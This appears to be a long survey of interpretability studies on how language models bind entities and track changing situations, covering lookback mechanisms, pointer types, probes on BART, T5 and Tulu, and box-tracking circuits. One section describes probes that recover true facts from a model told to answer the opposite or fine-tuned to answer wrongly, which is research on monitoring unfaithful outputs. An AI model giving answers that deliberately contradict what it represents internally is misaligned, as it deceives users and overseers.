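1. In the binding lookback, the activation at "coffee" holds an address made of two order IDs, for the second person and the second object. The question supplies matching pointers for Carla and the cup. The payload is the order ID of the coffee, which is the second drink.
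2. In the answer lookback, "second drink" becomes the pointer. It leads back to "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself.

To separate the pointer from the answer, the researchers wrote another story in which Carla and her cup come first and the cup contains tea. They copied the final token's activation from this story into the model's run on the original. When copied between layers 34 and 52, the activation made the model answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories but is the first drink in the original, just as tea is the first drink in the other story. When copied after layer 56, it made the model answer "tea". The final token therefore carries the answer's position in the order of drinks for nearly 20 layers before it carries the answer itself.

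Prakash and colleagues found the same sequence in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B, both also from 2024. They used only stories where the models had answered correctly, so the account doesn't cover the models' mistakes. Many other models could not do the task reliably, including Gemma 3 27B, from 2025, which was right 53% of the time.

### What each character knows

The binding lookback also explains how the model detects that a character doesn't know something. If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointers are for the first person and the second object. The address at "beer" combines the first person with the first object, and the address at "coffee" combines the second person with the second object. Neither address matches both pointers, and the model answers "unknown". When the researchers replaced the order ID of the person in the question with the other character's,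 the model named a drink instead.

Some stories add that Bob can see what Carla does, so he should know about the coffee. For these, the researchers propose a visibility lookback, in which the sentence about seeing gets its own ID and later tokens use that ID to fetch information about Carla. They tested this by copying activations from a story where one character could see the other into a story where he could not. Copying them at the sentence about seeing changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying them at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, copying at either place alone was not enough, but copying at both together worked. This is expected if the address is in one place, the pointer is in the other, and the two have to match. The researchers suspect that the payload is Carla's order ID, but they could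 not confirm this using stories with two characters.

In the lookback account, a model represents different characters' beliefs using one set of facts labelled by who was involved, rather than a separate board for each character. The question determines which labels have to match.

The stories test ignorance better than mistaken belief, because nobody refills a container and so no belief goes out of date. The researchers also tried BigToM, a collection of stories that includes false beliefs. They found the answer's pointer in almost the same layers but in different directions in the activations, and they call this evidence preliminary. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) builds on their account and reports a route to the stored value that involves no lookback, so lookbacks may not be the only method.

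### Three mechanisms that can disagree

An order ID is enough to identify a drink when there are only two. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger studied lists of up to 20 groups of entities and found that models also use two other kinds of pointer. They separated the three with pairs of texts like these:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First fact | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
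| Second fact | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third fact | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth fact | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The researchers copied the activation at the final token of the second text into the run on the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different food:

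| Mechanism | What the copied activation carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the place of the fact, which is second | jam |
| Lexical | the person in the question, who is Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a direct pointer to the answer, which is pie | pie |
| None of these | nothing that affects the answer | tea |

An answer of "pie" is ambiguous, because the model might already have retrieved the word from the second text. To rule this out, the researchers made Ann love cod in the second text, a food that does not appear in the original. If the model had already retrieved the word, it would still answer "cod", whereas a pointer to cod would fail because the original text does not contain it. The model did not answer "cod" at the layer used in the main tests, but it did one layer later, so it was able to name a food absent from the original.

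### Why some answers need a direct pointer

The lexical mechanism can answer "What does Tim love?" because "tea" comes after "Tim". An attention head can copy Tim's identity to "tea", and the final token can then attend to the food tagged with that identity. The same method fails for "Who loves tea?" because heads attend only backwards. The activation at "Tim" contains no information about the tea that follows, so the final token cannot retrieve Tim by matching on "tea".

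The model can solve this by storing a pointer back to "Tim" at the later word, "tea". When the question mentions tea again, attention heads carry this pointer from the earlier "tea" to the final token, where the model uses it to find "Tim". The mechanism is reflexive because the pointer came from "Tim", the same word it leads back to.

The model could also use the positional mechanism to answer this question, because Tim and the tea belong to the same numbered fact. Backward-only attention rules out only the lexical mechanism, so the model needs the reflexive mechanism when the fact's number is not reliable enough.

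Tests that blocked attention in Gemma 2 2B support this explanation. Each question identified the answer with a word that had already appeared in the list. When the answer came before that word in the list, the model had to fetch the pointer from the word's mention there. Blocking attention from the question word to this mention and the token after it, in layers 8 to 12, reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came after the word in the list, the model was still right 90% of the time, even when the question word was blocked from attending to any entity in the list at every layer.

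Feng and Steinhardt found that the activation at a country worked equally well for a different person, which seems to conflict with the lexical mechanism. But their texts contained only two or three pairs, and in such short lists a shared marker can determine the answer even if the country's activation also records the name. The story about Carla's tea shows the same thing, because the model would have kept answering "coffee" if the copied activation had pointed to the drink by her name.

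### Lists of twenty

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, all released in 2024. They wrote ten tasks, most with three entities in each group, such as a performer, a style of music and an instrument. They ran all nine models on two of the tasks, but only Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on all ten.

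With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled Gemma 2 2B's answers when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms became more important there. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its group, the lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last, and both contributed when it came in between. This pattern fits the fact that the model can attend only to earlier tokens.

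Many of the answers that none of the three exactly predicted came from groups close to the one indicated by position. Position therefore narrows the choice to part of the list but cannot reliably separate neighbouring groups. All nine models showed the same pattern, although position became more effective in larger Qwen models.

The weakness in the middle grew as the researchers increased the number of groups from 3 to 20. Adding groups also made the texts longer, so they padded the shorter texts with irrelevant sentences to match the length of those with 20 groups. The padding changed the results only slightly, so the number of entities mattered more than the number of words.

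The 20% figure comes from an experiment that deliberately makes the mechanisms disagree, so it does not measure accuracy. In ordinary text, all the available mechanisms lead to the same entity. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer those two shared. Gemma 2 2B answered correctly 98% of the time before the attention-blocking tests, so it can answer well even though one of its signals is imprecise.

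Zhou found that models are harder to steer to facts that lie close to others, which offers a geometric explanation for this imprecision. In lists of up to eight facts, the distance from each fact to its nearest neighbour accounted for 82% of the variation within models in how well the steering worked. The first fact was the easiest to steer to. The direction from the first fact to a later one stayed almost the same when Zhou deleted the facts that came after the later one. The model apparently assigns each fact an address as it reads it, and does not move earlier addresses to make room for later facts.

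### A formula for the combined effect

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score that each entity receives when the three mechanisms point to different groups:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*_pos · N(*i*; *i*_P, *σ*²) + *w*_lex[*i*_L] · 1{*i* = *i*_L} + *w*_ref[*i*_R] · 1{*i* = *i*_R}

*Y*ᵢ is the logit, or score before conversion to a probability, of the entity in group *i*. The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R, and the *w* terms set how strongly each counts. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single entity. N is a bell curve centred on *i*_P, which also gives some of the positional score to neighbouring groups. Its width depends on the place in a list of *n* groups:

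*σ* = *α*(*i*_P/*n*)² + *β*(*i*_P/*n*) + *γ*

In the example with four foods, the curve peaks at jam. Ale and pie, one place away on either side, get equal, smaller amounts from the curve. Ale also gets the lexical weight, and pie gets the reflexive weight. Tea, two places away, gets only a still smaller amount from the curve.

The researchers estimated the weights and the constants *α*, *β* and *γ* from Gemma 2 2B's answers to the music task. With 20 groups, the three mechanisms can point to 8,000 combinations of groups. They ran 150 patches for each combination, averaged the resulting probabilities, and kept some combinations aside for testing. The scores below measure the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 means that they are identical. The columns show whether the answer came first, second or third in its group:

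| Terms in the formula | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, as a curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, as a single point | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

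The full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for a purely positional account and 0.50 for a uniform guess. This contrast exaggerates how much the two additional mechanisms contribute, because the purely positional account assigns all the probability to one group and so does badly whenever the model's answers are spread over several. If the positional account instead spreads the probability across groups as a curve, it averages 0.76 on its own, and the additional mechanisms account for the rise to 0.95. In Qwen2.5 7B, the curve alone averages 0.83 on the same task and the full formula 0.93, so that model depends more on position.

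Removing the lexical term hardly matters when the answer comes first in its group, and removing the reflexive term hardly matters when the answer comes last, as the explanation of backward attention predicts. But the formula was fitted to averages over many texts and covers only the entities in the list, so a score of 0.95 does not mean it predicts 95% of individual answers.

### Filler between the facts

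Real texts rarely state 20 facts in a row, so the researchers placed up to 500 tokens of filler between groups to make the text more like ordinary prose. The filler used remarks such as "this is a known fact" that introduce nothing to track. In Gemma 2 2B on a version of the boxes task, the balance between the mechanisms changed little at first, even when the text was ten times as long.

With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied slightly more on position, although positional information was also becoming less precise. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Length therefore matters once it is large enough, even though it had little effect in the earlier comparison with padded lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the combination of a weaker lexical mechanism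 and less precise positional information may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

The form of the prompt may also affect how far positional signals spread. Tang and colleagues saw a similar spread between boxes when Gemma models processed an object's removal, but much less, if any, when the prompt included two worked examples.

### Newer designs rely less on position

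Like LLaMA, all nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* use rotary position encoding, which applies position information when an attention head compares two tokens. They use it the same way in every layer, but many newer models vary position encoding from layer to layer. In one design, some layers use position encoding and attend only to nearby tokens, while others attend to the whole text without it.

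Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same patching test on 22 models. Position had the largest share of the three mechanisms in all 13 models with a uniform encoding, reaching 65% in Qwen2.5 72B. In all nine models with a varied encoding, including Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and SmolLM3, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share. Position's share was only 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. These shares combine results from every part of the list and exclude answers that no mechanism predicted.

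The two groups of models also differ in their training, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three networks of 665 million parameters that differed only in design. The network with a uniform encoding gave 0.30 positional answers for every lexical or reflexive one. Restricting half of the layers to nearby tokens raised this ratio to 0.40, and removing position information from the other layers as well lowered it to 0.14. The ratio fell in the third network because its box names held less information about position. Probes on those names read a box's place in the list with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 94.8% in the uniform network. In both networks, the probes identified the object in the box about 99% of the time, which also confirms that a later word can store its partner's identity.

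This experiment does not explain the shift in every newer model. Gemma 3 uses position in all its layers, with different settings for local and global attention, so its shift must have another cause.

The design change improves some kinds of retrieval and makes others worse. When a long text contained several values to be returned together, the network without position information in its global layers found 80.8% of them, compared with 35.0% for the uniform network. But when it had to choose one of four keys that shared two of their four words, it was right only 57.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the uniform network. Entity tracking often requires distinguishing similar keys, since a text may mention several similar boxes or two jars.

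### Fixed squares and new entities

A language model has to create these addresses as it reads, for entities it may never have seen together before. In a long list, the positional addresses become harder to tell apart, even if nothing in the text changes. A game model does not have to create them because its board has the same squares in every game, with no new ones to interfere with the rest.

When a model gives a wrong answer about one of 20 boxes, the right contents may therefore still be stored at the word that introduced them, while an imprecise pointer leads to a neighbouring box. For a fairer comparison with board-state tracking, researchers could train a network on games whose squares receive new names at the start of each transcript. The network would then have to connect each name with a square before it could track the board, as a language model has to do with the entities in a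 text.

These experiments follow only the information that leads to the answer, so a model that appears to retrieve entities by pointer could also have a more complete, board-like representation elsewhere.

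## Reading the described situation from activations

To find out whether a language model represents more of a situation than it needs for one answer, researchers have to look for facts it was not asked about, as the Othello probes did for every square. Li, Nye and Andreas tried this with text in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), a year before the first Othello-GPT study. They used small versions of BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million).

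These two models have an encoder, which reads the whole input with attention in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the output using the encoder's activations. Later sentences can therefore change the encoder's vectors at earlier words, so the words of an opening description could hold the current state of what they describe.

### Beakers and text adventures

The researchers used two kinds of text. Alchemy texts begin with a description such as "the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 3 red" and continue with human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix. Kim and Schuster later re-examined beaker texts from Alchemy. TextWorld generates transcripts of simple adventure games in which a player walks between rooms, opens containers and picks things up. Li, Nye and Andreas fine-tuned each model to predict what comes next in these two kinds of text, then froze it and trained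 a probe on the encoder's activations.

The probe tests propositions, which are single statements such as "the first beaker has 2 green" or "the chest is open":

1. It runs the proposition through the same encoder as an ordinary sentence and averages the activations over its words.
2. It averages the activations in the text itself over the tokens that mention the entity. In Alchemy, these are the words of the opening description of that beaker. In TextWorld, they are all the mentions of the entity.
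3. It compares the two averages using a simple learned function.

For a beaker, the probe picks the amount *v* and colour *c* with the highest score:

score(*v*, *c*) = *e*(*v*, *c*) · (*Wz* + *b*)

where *e*(*v*, *c*) is the average for the proposition, *z* is the average from the text, and *W* and *b* are learned. In TextWorld, the probe labels each proposition true, false or unknown, because the player may not have looked inside the chest yet. A board has no squares with unknown contents, but texts leave many facts open.

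The table gives the percentage of entities for which every proposition was right, and of whole situations in which everything was right:

| Model or baseline | Alchemy: beakers | Alchemy: situations | TextWorld: entities | TextWorld: situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
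| BART, pretrained only | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuned without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Li, Nye and Andreas concluded that the encoding of the situation comes mainly from pretraining. The single-entity scores support this, since fine-tuning added only 1.4 points for T5 and 5.7 for BART on beakers. A network fine-tuned without pretraining did no better on beakers than an untrained one. In TextWorld it did do better, but it still scored about ten points below BART with pretraining alone. Fine-tuning mattered much more for whole situations, where it more than tripled T5's score on Alchemy and doubled BART's on TextWorld. The whole-situation scores are more relevant here because a board probe has to get the whole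 position right.

### What the probe could read

The untrained network's 64.9% is close to the 62.7% of beakers that kept their original contents. The probe reads the words that state those contents, so it can recover them even if the network has learned nothing. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows the same problem in other well-known probing results. Static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every text, predicted the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures fairly well (*R*² between 0.42 and 0.59), although Llama 2 did considerably better. Static vectors for "2 green" could likewise identify the contents of an untouched beaker, but they would not change if a later instruction emptied it.

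The changed beakers are therefore the real test. In Li, Nye and Andreas's analysis of BART, the probe's error rate was 13.3% on unchanged beakers and 44.6% on changed ones. By Kim and Schuster's count, about two thirds of the changed beakers ended up empty, so answering "empty" for every changed beaker would have been more accurate than the probe. Whenever the probe was wrong, it gave either the beaker's original contents or "empty". Together with the 3.1% accuracy that Kim and Schuster found on the hardest beakers, this suggests that the probe could detect, imperfectly, whether an instruction had emptied a beaker, but could read very little about the new contents that pouring and mixing produce.

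The linear probe's low scores may be partly due to the probe's own limits. A full BART decoder, trained to write out the final situation from the encoder's activations, got 53.5% of Alchemy situations completely right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe and none for a randomly initialised network. A decoder is powerful enough to work through some of the instructions itself, so this doesn't prove that the encoder had already done so. But it does make the linear probe's failures weak evidence that the information was missing.

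### Emptying a second beaker

Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the models use the information that the probe reads. They wrote two texts with the same opening description, followed by draining the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They took the encoder's activations from the first text and replaced those at the description of the second beaker with the corresponding activations from the second text. The combined activations should represent both beakers as empty, which neither text describes, and the decoder should then avoid instructions that need liquid from either beaker.

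With T5, 75.4% of the instructions generated after the edit were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. With BART, the share was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. The words describing the second beaker were identical in both texts, so the difference must come from information the encoder added to their representations after processing the later instruction.

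This is the same kind of evidence as the edits to Othello-GPT, but narrower. The experiment changed only whether a beaker was empty, the one kind of change the probe could read reasonably well. A program also had to write the instructions so that the researchers could check automatically which continuations were possible, and the models were fine-tuned on this more regular text. Nobody edited the activations to change a beaker from two units of green to three of brown, which would be closer to changing one square of a board.

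### Decodable but unused

A model may not use the information a probe can read from its activations when it generates text. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Baked-in State Probing*, raised this objection to the 2021 result and tested BART's predictions instead. They fine-tuned it on Alchemy in the same way, then had it rank 100 candidate sentences in each of 100 test situations where they knew exactly which instructions were possible. Its first choice was a possible instruction 48% of the time, compared with about 46% for a random choice. The linear probe had recovered the state of 75% of beakers from the same kind of model.

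Toshniwal and colleagues thought the model had most likely not learned to use its knowledge of the beakers when predicting the next sentence, but they acknowledged that it might instead have failed to capture the beakers' state. Kim and Schuster's later breakdown makes the second explanation more plausible than it seemed in 2022. If most of the probe's 75% score came from untouched beakers, that score hardly conflicts with the model's poor choices.

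Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained other copies of BART both to predict the next instruction and to write out the current contents of the beakers. One copy learned these as separate tasks, while another sometimes wrote the contents just before the instruction.

| Training | Beakers right | Whole situations right | Possible instruction chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
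| Next instruction only | 75.0% | 7.6% | 48% |
| Contents as a separate task | 92.2% | 57.8% | 70% |
| Contents sometimes written first | 90.1% | 49.3% | 74% |

Both copies chose better instructions, which suggests that poor tracking was at least part of the problem. But the copy that was best at giving the contents was not the best at choosing instructions, though with only 100 test situations, a four-point difference may be chance. Balogh and Jelasity's chess models show more clearly that a more readable state doesn't always lead to better choices, since training them to make the board readable barely made them harder to defeat.

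Interventions show that the encoded facts affect the output in at least some cases. Editing the representation so that the second beaker was empty changed what BART and T5 wrote, and exchanging binding vectors made LLaMA give the other person's city. Neither result refutes Toshniwal and colleagues, because a model can use one part of its representation, such as whether a beaker is empty, while another part is inaccurate or has no effect. Each edit supports only the claim that the model uses the facts that were changed.

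### Turning activations into a list of facts

A probe with a separate output for every possible fact is impractical for ordinary text, where any name can go with any country. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, avoided this by reading words and bindings separately. They studied Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Each text gives two people's countries, occupations and favourite foods. From a text about Carol and Samuel, the method should produce facts such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy) and WorksAs(Samuel, cleaner).

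The method applies four linear probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods, to the activation at every token in the middle of the network. Each probe outputs either a value in its category, such as "Italy", or no value. The method then pairs each country, occupation and food with the name whose activation is most similar to its own. The category determines the relation, so a country always becomes part of a LivesIn proposition.

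Ordinary similarity would not work, because nothing about the meaning of "Italy" resembles "Carol". The comparison has to use only the part of each activation that carries the binding:

*d*(*s*, *t*) = *z*ₛᵀ *U S*² *U*ᵀ *z*ₜ

Here *z*ₛ and *z*ₜ are the activations at two tokens, *U* extracts a subspace of 50 dimensions out of 5,120, and *S* weights those dimensions by their importance.

To find this subspace, Feng and colleagues started from a text with two names and two countries and erased the bindings. They moved the binding vectors of the two names to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries. The model could then only guess who lived where, so the average probability of the right answer was 0.5. Next, they pushed the names apart along a direction *x*, by adding it to one and subtracting it from the other, and pushed the countries apart along a direction *y*. Separating only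 the names cannot help, since the two countries would still carry the same marker. The probability, *F*(*x*, *y*), should rise above 0.5 only if the model treats *x* and *y* as matching. Near the erased state, this effect is given by the matrix of second derivatives

*H* = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ *F*(*x*, *y*)

The researchers then used a standard decomposition of *H* to find the pairs of directions that restore binding most strongly, and kept the top 50. This approach can find directions that the model can use for binding even if they vary little in the sample texts.

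They checked the result on texts about three people by swapping this part of the activations between two people at a time. For every pair, the model then swapped their countries, even though the search for the subspace had used texts about only two people. Swapping random subspaces of any size failed to swap the bindings without also swapping the identities.

### Stories, translations and wrong answers

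The researchers trained the word probes only on simple template sentences. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the templates as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. For comparison, they asked Tulu itself about each person. The table gives the share of texts for which all six facts were right and, in brackets, the average overlap between the extracted set of facts *A* and the true set *B*, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|. Getting five facts right and one wrong gives an overlap of 0.71.

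| Text | Propositional probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 (0.99) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| Stories | 0.55 (0.90) | 0.93 (0.98) |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 (0.78) | 0.40 (0.78) |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.07 (0.49) |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.55 (0.90) | 0.04 (0.48) |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.24 (0.76) | 0.06 (0.51) |
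| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 0.09 (0.68) | 0.00 (0.00) |

Much of the drop on stories and translations comes from the probes failing to recognise words. The food probe identified the right set of foods in 85% of the English stories but only 58% of the Spanish ones. If the errors of the four word probes were independent, all the words would be right in about 68% of the English stories, so perfect binding could have raised the score from 0.55 to little more than 0.68. The binding subspace was still essential, since using a random subspace instead reduced the overlap on templates to 0.33, the score expected from pairing each attribute with a person at random.

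The tests in the lower half of the table check whether the stored facts stay correct when the answers do not. In three of them, the text began with "Always answer the opposite." The answers became much worse, but the facts extracted by the probes barely changed. Because the instruction came before the description, it could have changed how the model encoded the facts. If it had come after the description, it could not have affected the earlier activations in a model that attends only backwards, so the probes would have given the same result regardless.

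In the last test, the researchers fine-tuned Tulu to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. It then got every fact wrong, but the probes still recovered many of them, although the share of texts they read perfectly fell from 0.26 to 0.09. In another experiment, where texts gave people's genders and occupations, stereotypes distorted the model's answers and, to a lesser extent, the bindings that the similarity measure found. Stored facts can therefore be more faithful to a text than the answers are and still be affected by the same biases.

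These cases also make it harder to show that models don't use decodable facts. To follow an instruction to answer the opposite, a model may well need the true fact. So when an answer doesn't match the stored fact, the model may have either ignored the fact or used it in an unexpected way.

The method works in a very small world whose categories the researchers chose in advance. With three people, the similarity measure no longer clearly separated the second from the third. Each category has only one relation, so the method could not record that Carol dislikes Italy or has never been there. Feng and colleagues describe their results as evidence that language models build symbolic models of a text. The words and bindings come from Tulu's activations, but the explicit list of propositions exists only after the researchers' procedure combines the two.

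### One vector or many tokens

A fixed set of linear probes can read the state of all 64 squares from one Othello-GPT activation vector at the latest move. Tulu represents Carol's name at one token, her country at another and her occupation at a third, so reading the situation requires the activations at all three tokens and a rule for matching them.

In the 2021 models, how widely the information was spread depended on the text. For Alchemy, probes could read a beaker's contents from the words describing that beaker, especially the colour word, but hardly at all from the description of another beaker. For TextWorld, probes did almost as well with tokens mentioning a randomly chosen other entity as with tokens mentioning the entity itself, and T5's accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. The encoder may have copied facts about the game to many tokens. But a probe could also score well without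 detailed information about the particular game, because the games share a room layout and always guessing the most common state gets most entities right.

Tang and colleagues count a representation as a global state only if it has a fixed length and contains every box, whichever box the question is about. Storage spread across markers and words does not meet this standard, because it grows with the text.

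The requirement suits games better than texts, however. A board has a fixed number of squares, but a story can keep introducing people and objects until a single vector has no room for them. A transformer also doesn't need to gather everything in one place, since its attention heads can reach the activations at every earlier token. What it does gather may depend on its task. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, fine-tuned language models to plan how to rearrange objects in a row of containers, then probed the vector from which each model predicts its next action. Models that planned well tended to keep what the plan required, such as which object to handle next, rather than the full arrangement. Li, Cao and Cheung argue that Othello cannot show whether a model keeps the full state or only what its task requires, because the set of legal moves already reveals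 most of the board. On this view, Othello-GPT has the whole board in one vector because predicting legal moves requires nearly all of it.

Tulu's activations contain more than the text itself, which weakens the argument against treating spread-out storage as a global state. The same probes and similarity measure find Carol's country in a template, in a story and often in a Spanish translation, so the model has already linked each fact to the person it is about before any question arrives. It seems reasonable to call this a global state for a text in which nothing changes, as long as the term does not imply that the model ever brings the facts together in one place.

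It is harder to read the situation from activations when a text reports changes. Feng and colleagues' procedure creates a proposition for every country it finds, so if Carol moved from Italy to Peru, it could at best place her in both. One could add a rule to keep only the latest country, but then the rule, not the model, would be updating the situation. To have a board-like state, the model itself would need to mark the old fact as out of date or store the new situation after the change. Tang and colleagues tried to read the updated contents of boxes from the activations at the sentences describing the changes, but could not.

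## What happens inside the model when the state changes

Tang and colleagues' unsuccessful search at the sentences describing changes was part of the most direct test so far of whether a language model keeps a record of the current state, like a game board. They got most of their results from CodeLlama-13B (2023) and repeated some experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B (both 2024). Their version of the boxes task names each object before its box, so a model can't get the answer by copying a phrase.

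### One box or all of them

The global probes predict the location of every object, which tests whether the model tracks the full state, as on a board. The local probes test whether it gathers only the contents of the queried box. Both read the activation at the final "the" of a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes placed fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects correctly at every layer, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Other probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned, so the activation held some information about the whole text, but it was not organized by box. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

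The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 exaggerates how well the local probes worked. Only about one in seven of the mentioned objects is in the queried box, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right roughly 85% of the time. The local probes found 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of the objects they reported were actually there. They recovered the box's contents moderately well, but far less accurately than probes recover the board from Othello-GPT.

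The global probes may have recovered almost no information about the other boxes. A probe that placed the objects in the queried box correctly and performed at chance on the rest would score about 25%, close to the observed result.

Tang and colleagues also tried the full stop after the last operation, where a board should already be readable, and the other words of the question. They got the best results from the word "the".

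### Looking for intermediate states

A model could instead store a box's new contents at the sentence that changes them, then retrieve them when asked. For example, by the end of "Put the watch into Box 1", the model has enough information to infer that Box 1 now holds the apple and the watch. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict a box's contents from the activations at its number in each operation. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes identified only 29% of the objects in the box at that point, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. In Llama 3.1 70B, they identified 51% of the objects, but only 15% of those they predicted were actually there.

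These probes read only the last layer, because the local probes had worked best near the end of the network. But at a box number in the middle of a text, the last layer is used to predict the next token, which is usually a full stop. In previous work, the markers that bind entities appeared in earlier layers. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison at the final "the", where the probes covered every layer.

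The model might also work through the changes layer by layer after reading the question. If so, when Box 1 holds an apple, then gains a watch, then a book, its original contents should be readable in earlier layers than its later contents. Tang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of these states and tested the probes on texts that the models had answered correctly. In both CodeLlama-13B and Llama 3.1 70B, older states became readable at about the same depth as the final state, and the probes read them less accurately.

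Parallel processing would produce this, because the successive contents of a box share most of their objects, so a representation of the final contents partly encodes the earlier ones. This overlap also makes the test fairly insensitive, since a brief intermediate state would be hard to distinguish from the final one.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studied models trained specifically to follow a series of swaps, and those models did combine the changes layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that the boxes texts do little to encourage this because each operation names the objects it affects.

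### Adding an object

If the model doesn't update a stored state, it must account for the operations in some other way. For additions, Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B treats a sentence such as "Put the watch into Box 1" much like another line of the opening description. They traced one circuit for objects from the description and another for added objects. Both had the four groups of heads already known from texts in which nothing moves.

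The two circuits shared some of the heads that work at the final "the", where the model locates the object and retrieves its identity. They shared very few of the heads that bind an object to its box when the text first pairs them. Yet the binding heads were the most interchangeable. Each circuit still worked when the researchers replaced its binding heads with those from the other circuit, so different heads were doing the same job in different kinds of sentence.

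Both circuits also encoded an object's position in the same way. The researchers searched for the directions in the activation at "the" that carried the position of a described object. When they copied only the part of the activation along those directions from another text, the model's answers shifted as reliably for added objects as for described ones. Directions chosen for added objects worked equally well for described ones. The results were similar in Gemma 2 2B.

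An addition therefore seems to create a second entry for Box 1 and leave the original unchanged. To answer correctly, the model has to combine the two. After a single addition, the first object CodeLlama-13B named was correct 91% of the time, but its full answer was correct only 19% of the time. It usually listed only the original contents or only the added objects. The circuit explains how the model finds one object, but not how it would produce a complete list.

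### A tag on the removed object

A removal is harder to trace because the model succeeds by not mentioning the removed object. Tang and colleagues first put an apple and a cake in Box 0 and measured how highly the model ranked "apple" as the next word after "Box 0 contains the", with and without an earlier sentence removing the apple. They then put the apple and the cake in Box 1, removed the apple from there, and again asked about Box 0.

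Adding a removal sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, perhaps because it made clearer what kind of answer was wanted. The removed object's score rose least, so it fell in the ranking. It also fell, though by less, when the removal was from a box the question did not ask about. Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested, including some without special training on code, showed this pattern.

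The model therefore seemed to mark the apple as gone from everywhere. This causes no errors in the standard task, where each object occurs only once.

Tang and colleagues trained probes for each of the 700 object-box pairs to tell whether the object had never been in the box, was in it, or had been removed from it. In "Remove the jar from Box 3", both "jar" and "3" carried this information by about the fifth to tenth layers, and "3" carried it more clearly. This might suggest that the model records the removal of this particular jar from this particular box.

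Interventions showed otherwise. The researchers erased the information from an activation *h* by removing every part of it that the probe could use:

*h*′ = *h* − *W*⁺*Wh*

where *W* contains the probe's weights and *W*⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a kind of inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. Erasing the information at "jar" in an early layer made the model name the jar again. Erasing it at "3" had no such effect, whether in one layer or in many. The record of which box the jar had left was readable, but the model did not use it. What it used was a remove tag on the object alone.

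For additions, erasing the corresponding information at the box number made the model leave out the added object and keep the others. The model thus attaches an addition to the box but a removal to the object.

Tang and colleagues could not find out how the tag later lowers the object's score. When they copied the activations of a whole removal sentence from a text that removed a different object, the removal transferred to the object in the matching position only about 15% of the time, so position is probably not the main signal.

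A move combines the two operations. When the model processes "Move the book from Box 2 to Box 1", it puts a remove tag on "book" and a signal at the "1" that the book is now in Box 1. The signal must be able to outweigh the tag, because a tag that suppressed the book completely would also keep the model from listing it among Box 1's contents. The experiments do not show how the signal does this.

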